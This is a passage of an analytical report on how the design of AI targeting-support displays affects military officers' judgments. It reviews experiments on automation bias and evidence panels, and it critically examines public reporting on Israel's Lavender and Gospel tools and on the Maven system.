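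The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets made the right choice, but the object the stranger carried made a large difference. If the published model is an ordinary logistic regression, its parameters imply that in the sharper clips of the first series the cadets chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle and about 29 percent when the stranger had a camera. So the cadets often shot somebody they should have spared, and correct labels didn't noticeably help them. In the second series they were right about 95 percent of the time, which left little room for correct labels to help.

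With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the sharper clips of the first series, the estimated effect of a correct label is zero, but the margin of error includes shifts of about ten percentage points in either direction on a fifty-fifty choice.

Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, so the cadets may have ignored them. The researchers also suggest that people trust what they see for themselves more than a system's output. If that is right, an officer watching live video of the truck may pay little attention to the label beside it, but an officer who gets only "military truck, 0.74" has nothing to compare the label with. Dobos and colleagues warn that it would be hasty to conclude that such tools will have no effect in real operations.

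### Labels about the adviser

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, varied what people learned about their adviser. They recruited 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each.

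In most rounds, participants answered, then received advice from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst" and could change their answer. The message also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing and training. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants changed.

| Adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 8.5 | 11.7 |
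| Still in testing | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Machine | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| Human analyst | 6.1 | 11.1 |

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. The description made little difference to the public's answers, though it did make a significant difference in the full sample of 9,000 people, which included older and less educated respondents. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person mattered little to either group.

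The description of the adviser changed about 4 in 100 of the cadets' answers. If officers lose authorship only when the display changes their decision, they would keep authorship of the other 96. Across 1,000 recommendations, the label would still change about 39 decisions.

Elsewhere in their paper, Kahn and colleagues give higher rates of switching: 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public. They don't explain the difference. The lower rates may cover only the five easier rounds, in which people could see more of the aircraft and so should rely less on advice. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public.

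The paper's raw figures probably understate automation bias. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the machine's advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice from the machine in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). But 516 is about the number of easier rounds in which the cadets got any advice from the machine, so the total appears to include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the rounds in which the machine was wrong. It gives better measures of automation bias, predicting that cadets follow the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, about twice the raw rates.

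The figure for algorithm aversion has a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of the 516 trials, or 44.4 percent, and the public in 45.1 percent. They appear to count every trial in which the machine was right and the participant didn't switch, including those in which the participant had already given the right answer. The machine was right in about half of the trials, or roughly 258, so if all 229 were rejections, cadets would have rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations.

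In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the 258 trials in which the machine was right, its answer matched theirs in about 199. In the other 59 or so, the cadets were wrong, and they switched to the machine's answer about half the time. On the same assumption, they gave up a right answer for a wrong one about one time in ten. This reconstruction is rough, but the cadets look more like people checking the advice than people averse to it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have kept their answers out of confidence instead of distrust. Their conclusion that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice is therefore not well supported.

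It isn't clear why the cadets did better than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and teaching about AI may have helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with. The public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The gap in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores. In the same regression, how much people knew about AI and had used it made no detectable difference, which counts against teaching about AI as the explanation.

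### Who recommends the strike

Rejecting a machine's correct answer can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew overrode it.

Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues studied whether military personnel making targeting decisions would defer to a machine because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because they doubted AI. The project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, treats both errors as possible. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military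 Support* (2026). The Journal of Conflict Resolution published the results online in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026).

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

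The result for collateral damage could arise without any special reluctance to let machines decide the gravest cases. When there are more civilians nearby, a mistaken strike does more harm and a correct one does less good, so an officer should want to be surer of the target. As with the threshold for showing a truck on the screen, the officer should approve a strike when the identification is more than 50 percent likely to be right if a mistaken strike is as bad as missing a real target, and more than 6/7 (about 86 percent) likely if it is six times as bad. Suppose an officer thinks a human analyst's identifications are right 90 percent of the time and the software's are right 80 percent of the time. The officer will approve both recommendations at the first threshold and only the analyst's at the second, without trusting the software any less.

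The gap also doesn't show which group of participants was making the mistake. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, so measuring it requires knowing which strikes ought to go ahead. If the human-sourced strikes were poor, the participants who approved them were trusting people too much. A comparison between sources would also miss any deference that people give equally to both, for example if officers approved everything that reached them in a tidy format.

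Extra detail may have closed the gap because people use the source of a recommendation as a proxy for its quality. When they know nothing else, the fact that a human analyst produced it is a reason to trust it, and when they can see the evidence they need the proxy less. But people may also find a longer explanation reassuring whatever it contains. Giving some participants details that weaken the case for the strike could help tell these possibilities apart. If approvals still went up, the added detail would be persuading people regardless of its content.

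Kahn and colleagues' cadets barely distinguished between human and machine advisers, whereas the Israeli participants did. The cadets had just looked at the aircraft themselves. People who have to judge a strike from someone else's account have more reason to care whether it comes from a human or a machine.

### What these experiments can't show

None of these experiments tested line 2 directly, by changing the order of a queue or the colour of a box in a modern targeting tool and counting approvals. *Black Box Warfare* comes closest to a real tool, but it tested the effects of a recommendation's source and the detail that came with it.

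The participants were also under much less pressure than an officer in a war. Kahn and colleagues' survey took a typical cadet twelve minutes and earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the marks for a course. No lives were at stake, and no participant had forty more recommendations to review or was limited to the few seconds per approval that press reports described in Gaza. Pressure could make people more or less careful, since a tired officer might approve recommendations without checking them, while one who expects to answer for a mistake might check everything.

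Short experiments also can't show what happens after months with a tool that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the West Point experiment, the advice was wrong half the time. A real tool with that error rate wouldn't stay in use for long, and people are most likely to miss the rare mistakes of the more accurate tools that do.

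Kahn and colleagues also point out that their design could detect people acting on bad advice, but not people failing to act because the machine gave no alert. When people overlooked the nuclear device in Yeh and colleagues' experiment, they made something close to the second kind of error. A targeting tool can cause this error by leaving a clinic out of its search radius, and an officer who then approves the strike has neither rejected advice nor accepted a false statement.

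Most of the tasks also had a correct answer, unlike a judgment about whether civilian harm would be excessive. *Black Box Warfare* raised the collateral damage in some scenarios, but nobody has yet tested whether the way a tool words or orders the facts about that damage changes what officers do.

The main limitation of these experiments is that none measured whether the judgments were the participants' own. A cadet who changes an answer after getting advice may have looked again and noticed the tapered wing, or may have simply accepted the suggestion, and both count as a switch. A cadet who keeps the first answer may have weighed the advice or ignored it. Switching rates can therefore show how much a display influences people, but not whether they are still judging the reasons.

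### Which influences an officer could defend

The results support a modest form of line 2. The order of evidence, highlighting, the source of a recommendation and the description of an adviser all changed what at least some participants did. They give much less support to the idea that every feature of a display influences people, because the researchers detected no effect of gain-or-loss wording or of labels on visible objects in the officers and cadets they tested. The inevitability argument doesn't require every feature to have an effect, but a vendor who wants to excuse a particular feature can't assume that any other choice would have swayed officers as much.

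These influences also differ in whether the officer could defend them. Hardly anyone would say "I thought the truck was military because that report came first", and nobody would offer the position of an arrow as a reason for missing a nuclear device. But "I took the advice more seriously because the system had been thoroughly tested" is a good reason. On this evidence, order and highlighting threaten authorship more than the description of the adviser does, even though that description may change as many decisions.

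Kahn and colleagues decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the adviser labelled as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets couldn't have known this, and they were right to treat testing as relevant, but trusting the label couldn't have made their answers more accurate. An accurate label on a targeting tool could mislead officers in the same way. Suppose a vendor tests its software thoroughly on summer footage and puts "extensively tested" beside every recommendation. When snow covers the farm, the label will still be there, and officers who respond sensibly to it will be trusting the tool for a reason that no longer applies.

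## Trials of displays that show evidence instead of a verdict

A label such as "extensively tested" gives officers a reason to trust a recommendation but no information about the truck. Some designers have instead tried showing the evidence and leaving more of the conclusion to the user. The US Navy did this in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, after two disasters in the Persian Gulf.

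In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking warplane and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Johnston and Paris also trace the programme to the attack on the frigate USS Stark the year before, when the crew did not fire on an Iraqi aircraft and its missiles killed 37 of them. Making crews quicker or slower to fire could not have prevented both incidents.

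The research began with Hutchins and Kowalski's *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (1993), which counted 148 errors in simulator sessions with ten teams. The most common error, with 33 cases, was losing track of the overall situation. In 21 cases, team members didn't act on something a colleague had told them. In later tests, teams confused one aircraft's number with another's, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and kept their first view of a threat whatever they learned afterwards.

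### The Navy's evidence panel

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype display that came out of this work. One panel plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, so that officers didn't have to remember them. Another showed which responses the ship's orders called for and when to make them. A third, called "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current view of an aircraft, what was unknown about it, and what an officer would have to assume to accept that view.

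The assumptions were the unusual part. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain that the software tried to fit all the data to each possible conclusion, and turned whatever didn't fit into an assumption. For the truck by the barn, a panel of this kind might show the following under "military":

- for: it spent the night beside an ammunition depot
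- against: men unloaded flour from it this morning
- unknown: who owns it
- assumption: the flour is for soldiers

An officer who reads the last line can ask whether there are any soldiers nearby to feed. In a naval example from Morrison and colleagues, a commander may have to assume that an aircraft is carrying a weapon to treat it as a threat, and can send a friendly aircraft to look.

Hutchins and colleagues distinguish command displays, which give instructions without reasons, from status displays, which show what is known about the situation. They class their prototype as mainly a status display. Someone who receives only a command to engage has to work out the reasons for it, and a crew under attack may not have time.

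### What the naval trial found

Eight expert teams, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, ran four simulated peacekeeping missions. They used only their existing displays in two missions and added the prototype in the other two. The missions involved many aircraft and ships whose intentions were hard to determine.

At set moments the researchers asked the two officers which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Officers using the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a mission. There was no difference late in the mission, when the dangerous contacts may have been obvious. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they passed each other less sensor data by voice. They issued warnings and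 pointed fire-control radar at contacts about as often with the prototype as without it. On average they rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

These results are more relevant to the Stark's kind of failure than to the Vincennes's. Morrison and colleagues don't report how often teams attacked a harmless aircraft or came close to doing so. In their opinions of the displays, officers rated the evidence panel highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly and neutral aircraft, but they spent more of their time on the panels for quick decisions.

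The trial also can't show what the evidence panel contributed, because Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the panels separately. The panel of required responses is a more likely cause of the extra defensive actions, because it reminded officers to take them. The version they tested was also an earlier one than their paper describes. It had no built-in map, and it included a panel of coloured squares comparing each aircraft with known threats, which the designers dropped because officers didn't like it or use it as intended. The programme's last experiment couldn't isolate the evidence panel either, because Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned to compare eight teams that had both the display and special training with eight that had neither.

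### A display that was not supposed to filter

In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski expected the new display to show only contacts that might matter. By 1996 the designers had decided instead that it should not filter the data or process it much. Officers who tried early versions had said they wanted the raw data when deciding whether to engage.

The prototype still listed contacts by priority, with tags such as "immediate" and "watch". The later version turned the list into a row of buttons, with the highest priority on the left and the lowest on the right. The buttons moved when priorities changed, which Morrison and colleagues considered an advantage because the movement would draw officers' attention away from an aircraft they had fixed on. The prototype also showed its own assessment of whether the selected contact was a threat, together with the evidence for and against it.

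The officers seem to have noticed this, as the changes they asked for included a way to overrule the priorities and threat assessments, and a list that showed more contacts. An officer who doubted a contact's high ranking could at least check the evidence panel to find out the reason for it.

How a display shows uncertainty also matters. St. John, Callan and colleagues (2000), in *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, complain that military staffs usually remove uncertainty from the picture before a commander sees it. They gave 28 Marines five minutes to study a battle map, then asked them to draw from memory where enemy units would be in six hours. Some maps gave the forecast in words, some used dotted arrows, some outlined the area a unit might reach, and some gave no forecast. Marines who saw arrows remembered the direction of movement better than those who read it in words or had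 to work it out. The finding is tentative because the statistics treat 28 people as 72 independent observations. If it holds, officers can learn different things from two displays that contain the same evidence.

In their second experiment, Marines with less experience of operations centres more often chose to wait when they knew little about the enemy's strength and position, while experienced Marines chose similar plans regardless of how much they knew. Perhaps the experienced Marines assumed that their information was uncertain whatever the map showed.

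### Evidence for several hypotheses

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a similar idea for machine learning and called it evaluative AI. A medical system built this way would list diseases A and C as the likeliest and show evidence for and against whichever one the doctor wanted to consider, instead of giving A as the diagnosis.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such an aid using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *x*, the weight is

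log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

which is positive when the evidence favours the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. Suppose again that the depot report is three times as likely if the truck is military and the flour report three times as likely if it is civilian. Their weights for "military" are log 3 and −log 3, or about 1.1 and −1.1, and they cancel whichever report came first.

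Adding the weights assumes that the reports are independent. If a second source repeats the depot report and the tool counts it again, the total becomes log 3, and an officer who began at 50 percent ends at 75 percent instead of 50. Le and colleagues allow for corrections by scaling each feature's weight by how important the user thinks the feature is. Their example is a doctor who disregards dense hair in a photograph of a possible skin cancer.

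In one set of experiments, members of the public judged from six features whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw evidence about all three prices but no prediction. The second group was more accurate and took no longer. When the model was wrong, the second group gave the same answer as the model 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for the first group. When the model was right, the second group gave a different answer 24.4 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for the first.

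Which display is better therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. If those four rates stayed the same at every level of accuracy, and following a bad prediction were as harmful as rejecting a good one, showing evidence alone would be better only when the model was wrong more than about 24 percent of the time. If the model were wrong 5 percent of the time, following a bad prediction would have to be about six times as harmful as rejecting a good one for evidence alone to be better. That could easily be true of a strike on a house, but it is less obviously true of a strike on a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

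Participants' explanations of their choices also showed that those who saw evidence for all the prices relied more on that evidence and less on what they already knew. This may have helped them in a task about house prices. But an officer who knows that the bakery next door sends its trucks past the depot needs to keep that in mind, even though the panel doesn't show it.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. Participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each person, and could win up to £6 for accuracy. One group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their estimates were not significantly better, and people engaged with the evidence only superficially. In the trial by Le and colleagues, some of the evidence was on screen from the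 start, and participants had only six facts to take in.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) is the most revealing of these experiments about authorship. Benk and Miller asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help. Others saw a recommendation that was right 70 percent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

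Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation, in any of its three forms, needed less evidence before they said the theme was there. Benk and Miller measure this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two cases apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. The amount they needed, written *c*, was about 1.16 without help. It fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with an explained one.

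If people tell the cases apart moderately well (a sensitivity of 1 on the theory's scale), the larger drop in threshold would raise the share of real themes they accept from about 25 to 37 percent, and the share of false ones from about 5 to 9 percent. If the question were whether a truck is military, the display would nearly double the share of civilian trucks that officers accept as targets. The officer or the headquarters should decide how much evidence is enough, but this display would have changed that standard without anyone choosing to.

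Adding an explanation made the shift in people's threshold larger, which is a reason for caution about the finding in *Black Box Warfare* that added detail made people more willing to accept software's recommendations. People who had tools for exploring alternatives alongside a recommendation still lowered their threshold by 0.21. The Navy's prototype also showed a verdict beside its evidence.

People who explored evidence without a recommendation set their threshold only 0.09 lower than with no help, and the difference was not significant. Benk and Miller conclude that this design preserves people's own standard. Their data are also compatible with a real shift, because the margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.21 to a rise of 0.03, which includes the effect of the bare recommendation.

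These participants were also slower, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. At those speeds, an officer would get through about 74 cases an hour instead of 125.

House prices, incomes and word puzzles are very different from targeting, and all the participants were members of the public. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart but shifted their thresholds just as much. This is weak evidence that expertise might not protect officers from such shifts, since knowledge of word puzzles is not much like years of command experience.

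### Answering before the advice

Another approach keeps the recommendation but asks users to form their own judgment first. Le and colleagues review several versions of this approach, called cognitive forcing. People may have to give a provisional answer before the advice appears, request the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. These procedures reduce reliance on wrong advice, but they take longer and people trust the system less. Kornowicz notes that in a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, making people request or wait for the recommendation reduced overreliance without improving performance.

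Asking experts to answer first can make them rely too little on the machine's advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists reading X-rays used the advice less when they had answered first, even though the machine was more accurate. A radiologist who has written down a diagnosis has a reason to defend it, and an officer who had written down a judgment would too.

Participants in the West Point experiment did a military task and gave their own judgment before seeing the advice. Answering first may help explain why cadets changed so few answers, but Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice before answering, so they couldn't test this. It can't explain why the cadets did better than the public, because both groups answered first.

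Asking for the officer's judgment before showing the recommendation leaves a record of what the officer thought before the tool could influence the answer, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. Suppose an officer enters "civilian, unloading flour", sees the recommendation and changes the answer to "military". A reviewer can then ask what changed. "The report said the flour was going to a barracks" is a much better answer than "the score was 0.74", because it suggests that the officer judged the reasons instead of following the display. The record is of little use if the officer has five seconds and enters a guess to make the recommendation appear.

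### The framing that remains

A display that omits the verdict still frames the evidence, and in a targeting tool it may still reveal the verdict. People in the puzzle experiment couldn't infer the answer from being shown a puzzle, since the theme might or might not be there. But if a targeting tool shows only trucks that score above 0.5, an officer who sees a balanced panel of evidence about one of them already knows the software's verdict. A judgment-first procedure has the same weakness, because the officer first sees the truck after the tool has selected it.

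Someone also has to choose the hypotheses, decide which facts to list and describe how strong each one is. Le and colleagues describe a scale with seven categories, from "decisive" evidence against a hypothesis to "decisive" evidence for it. A cut-off between "strong" and "decisive" can mislead in the same way as labelling every score above 0.70 "confirmed". The number of items listed can mislead too. Suppose five reports are each 1.2 times as likely if the truck is military, and one is five times as likely if it is civilian. An officer who starts at 50 percent should end at about 33 percent, but will see five items suggesting the truck is military and one suggesting it is civilian.

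These displays can replace one framing with another that better reflects the reasons for a recommendation. If the men with the flour were found to have been at a different truck, a score of 0.74 might rise to 0.85 without the officer learning why. On an evidence panel, the line about flour would disappear, and the officer could see what had changed and judge how much it mattered. This depends on officers having time to read the panel and actually reading it, which Kornowicz's participants hardly did.

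All of these aids also dealt with questions of fact, such as the identity of an aircraft or the sale price of a house, where each piece of evidence can count for or against an answer. Evidence alone cannot show whether six expected deaths are excessive. For that question, a display can only show the estimated deaths and military advantage side by side, with the uncertainty of each, and leave the officer to compare them.

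## What is known about displays in fielded targeting systems

Outsiders seldom see the screens that officers use in a war, and they can't run experiments on them. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that without privileged access it is hard to tell what a decision support system contributed to a particular strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that nobody can fully judge reports about Israel's tools unless the military opens the tools to inspection.

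The public evidence consists of official statements, the accounts of a few named witnesses and many more unnamed ones, and inferences from figures such as the number of strikes in a day. Officials know their systems but have reasons to defend them. Unnamed witnesses may know exactly what happened where they worked, but readers can't check who they are. The inferences depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

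### Three accounts of Lavender

Israel's targeting tools in Gaza include the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender, which suggests people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender began with *‘Lavender’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers, who said the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and marked up to 37,000 people as possible targets. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

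The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. A longer IDF statement (2024), last updated in October 2026, sets out the rules analysts must follow. In December 2024 the Washington Post published its own investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, for which it interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymously.

| | Israeli military | Abraham's officers | The Post's sources |
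|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender gives | Linked records about people | A rating from 1 to 100 | A percentage score |
| Further evidence required | An analyst's independent examination | A check that the target is a man | Two human sources, later one, sometimes none |
| Time spent on a target | No figure | About 20 seconds | Three minutes to five hours |
| Civilian harm | A separate assessment for each strike | A fixed limit of up to 15 or 20 deaths for each junior militant | About 15 deaths for each low-level militant |

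These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes its rules and the witnesses describe what people did. The military could require analysts to examine every target, and many analysts could still fail to do so. The official statements are good evidence of the rules but weak evidence that people followed them. Even the rule that Lavender can't be the "sole basis" for a target might not exclude much, since an officer who also listened for a male voice technically had a second basis.

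One of the military's denials is harder to reconcile with the evidence. It told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Yet in February 2023 an officer introduced as Colonel Yoav, who led data science and AI in the signals intelligence unit, described such a method at a Tel Aviv University conference. His unit starts with a known group, studies the people close to its members and calculates their features. They then "rank results and determine thresholds", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*. He did not name Lavender, but Human Rights Watch (2024) believes he was describing either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology. The military's longer official statement doesn't repeat the denial about prediction.

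An Israeli officer has said publicly that the military ranks people and that humans choose the cut-off. Only unnamed witnesses have described how the military used the ranking in Gaza after October 2023.

### A threshold that moved

One of Abraham's unnamed sources, a senior officer called B, made the most serious claim about the cut-off. He said that commanders kept demanding more targets, and that on days when no one's rating was high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the cut-off was low, he added, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

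Suppose a man, one of two million residents, has a rating of 70. If the threshold drops from 80 on Monday to 65 on Tuesday, he becomes a target, even though he has done nothing in between and nobody has learned anything new about him. This fails the stability condition, because his label changed when only the demand for targets had changed.

A defender could reply that thresholds should change when the harm from mistakes changes. In the earlier threshold formula, *a*/(*a* + *b*), *b* is now the harm of leaving a militant alone. If intelligence pointed to an assault on a town the next morning, *b* would be larger and the threshold could reasonably fall, although the legal presumption that people whose status is in doubt are civilians limits how far.

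A shortage of targets is not a reason to lower the threshold, since it doesn't change how bad it is to strike a civilian or to miss a militant. It may even call for a higher threshold, because the people added by lowering the bar may be less dangerous. B. said that they "don't really endanger soldiers". If striking a civilian is three times as bad as missing a militant, the threshold is 0.75. If the additional people are only half as dangerous as the earlier ones, missing one of them is half as bad, and the threshold rises to about 0.86.

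Lowering the rating threshold makes old accuracy figures misleading if people with lower ratings are less likely to be militants. Abraham's sources said that the army began to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale after staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found 90 percent of them correctly identified. If the list then held 30,000 people, 3,000 of them marked by mistake, and a lower threshold added 7,000 more, of whom only 60 percent were militants, the additions would include 2,800 mistakes. The error rate for the whole list would rise from 10 percent to nearly 16 percent, and an officer who still relied on the 90 percent figure would underestimate the errors, especially among the new names. Apart from the 90 percent and the total of 37,000, the numbers in this example are invented.

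The label "militant" may have been applied loosely in Lavender's training data. Another unnamed source, who worked with the team that trained the system, told Abraham that the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If so, a high rating partly reflected that someone communicated like a civil servant, and an officer could not have learned this from the number.

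The ratings had another weakness that officers could have known about. People in Gaza often changed phones during the war or gave them to relatives, and B. said this caused most of Lavender's mistakes. If a militant hands his phone to his brother, the software may follow the phone and make the brother a target, although his own conduct hasn't changed. The display doesn't show that the phone changed hands, which would clear him.

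### Twenty seconds or five hours

Kahn and colleagues, whose West Point experiment is described earlier, wrote in a footnote that initial reports that officers had only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". They cited the Post's investigation and concluded that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted.

The article supports part of this. Its sources said that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel. But one person told the Post that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, as Abraham's officers had said. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in one division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. The investigation is good evidence against the claim that every target got 20 seconds, but it also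 makes it more likely that some got no more than that.

The two figures may describe different stages of the work. The military says that the intelligence officers who identify targets are not the commanders who decide to strike, so B.'s 20 seconds could have come before or after someone else's longer examination. The period also matters, and Abraham's witnesses disagree about it. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, while others said the army did not approve wholesale use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks in.

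Strike counts don't show how long anyone spent vetting each target, because the same rate fits a careful process and a careless one equally well. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who interviewed soldiers, calculated that the military was hitting about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. According to the Post, some 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the centre that produced targets. Each target could have had 50 minutes of vetting if 100 soldiers were doing it at a time, but only five minutes if ten were.

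B. described his part as "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". By the definition of authorship used here, those decisions were not his. In his 20 seconds he checked only the target's sex, which is relevant because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not the brother with the borrowed phone.

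However, the army's instructions, rather than the display, seem to have taken the decision away from the officer. Abraham's sources said the army had in effect told them to treat Lavender's output as an order, with no duty to look at the intelligence behind it. A different colour or a better-worded label would have changed little for an officer under that instruction. If Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders had accepted the level of confidence, those commanders set a policy that accepted one mistake in ten, but that doesn't show that any of them had judged whether a particular man was a militant.

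### Suggestions, lights and alerts

The IDF's description of the Gospel supports the first line of the inevitability argument. The IDF says the tool fuses data and suggests that analysts focus their research on objects more likely to be military, so its official purpose is to direct attention. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said publicly that analysts used to produce about 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day. An analyst who once built the case for a target from scratch would now mostly review cases the software had begun.

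Senior commanders may not have known whether a recommendation came from software. Former senior officials told the Post that an analyst could double-click to see the information behind a prediction, but that reports to senior commanders didn't distinguish software's recommendations from those of human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," one of them said. Such a report fails the sensitivity condition, because it would look the same whether it was based on two informants or one algorithm. Leaving out the source may have mattered, since participants in the Israeli replica-interface experiment approved fewer strikes when they knew the information came from software.

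The clearest report of colour in a fielded display comes from one unnamed soldier, who told the Post that his unit had to estimate the civilians at risk in a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby tower and divided by the number of people who normally lived in the district. A traffic light turned green when a building's occupancy was 25 percent or less, and the building could then be passed to a commander for a decision.

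The light should turn green as people leave, but it can also turn green when phone batteries die. If 400 people live in a district and 200 phones are connected, the estimate is 50 percent. If a power cut then disconnects half of those phones, the estimate falls to 25 percent and the light turns green, though nobody has left. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and that the territory's only power station had stopped working. Counting phones also misses young children altogether.

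The colour is also based on the wrong quantity, the share of residents, when proportionality depends on the number of people likely to die. A quarter of the residents is three people in a twelve-person house and 100 in a 400-person tower, yet both buildings would get a green light. Because the reported formula uses figures for the whole district, it apparently couldn't distinguish an empty building from a crowded shelter next door.

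A second coloured display is better documented. In October 2023 the military showed journalists a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, each coloured by the share of its residents who had left, with labels for hospitals, mosques and shelters. Human Rights Watch later found data for the same 620 blocks in the source code of a public Israeli website, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The labels give officers reasons that bear directly on a strike, while the accuracy of the colours depends on the population figures and phone data behind them.

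Abraham also reported on a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but did not confirm other technical details. Such an alert gives officers the target's location, which helps them schedule a strike. But when a man arrives home in the evening, his wife and children may be with him. The alert would present his arrival as a prompt to attack, even though it makes an attack more likely to kill his family.

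### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the command's AI tools help soldiers make "smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on how the system had performed in Iran. Official confirmation that AI tools were used in the war gives outsiders little information about what officers saw.

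The best descriptions of the screen come from explanations and demonstrations outside the war. CSIS has described yellow boxes around potential targets and a ranked choice of weapons. Newsmax reports an online demonstration in which a Pentagon official explained how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighs the available aircraft and weapons, and gives the commander options. In this description, the object is called a "threat" before the commander considers it, and the options concern how to strike. Aircraft availability can help a commander choose between weapons, but it is a bad reason to approve the strike.

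Reports that Maven also ranks the targets themselves are weaker, and they disagree about the sorting rule:

- The Zambian Observer's *Targeting at “Machine Speed*, relaying three unnamed people whom the Washington Post had interviewed, said that Maven prioritises targets with the help of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.
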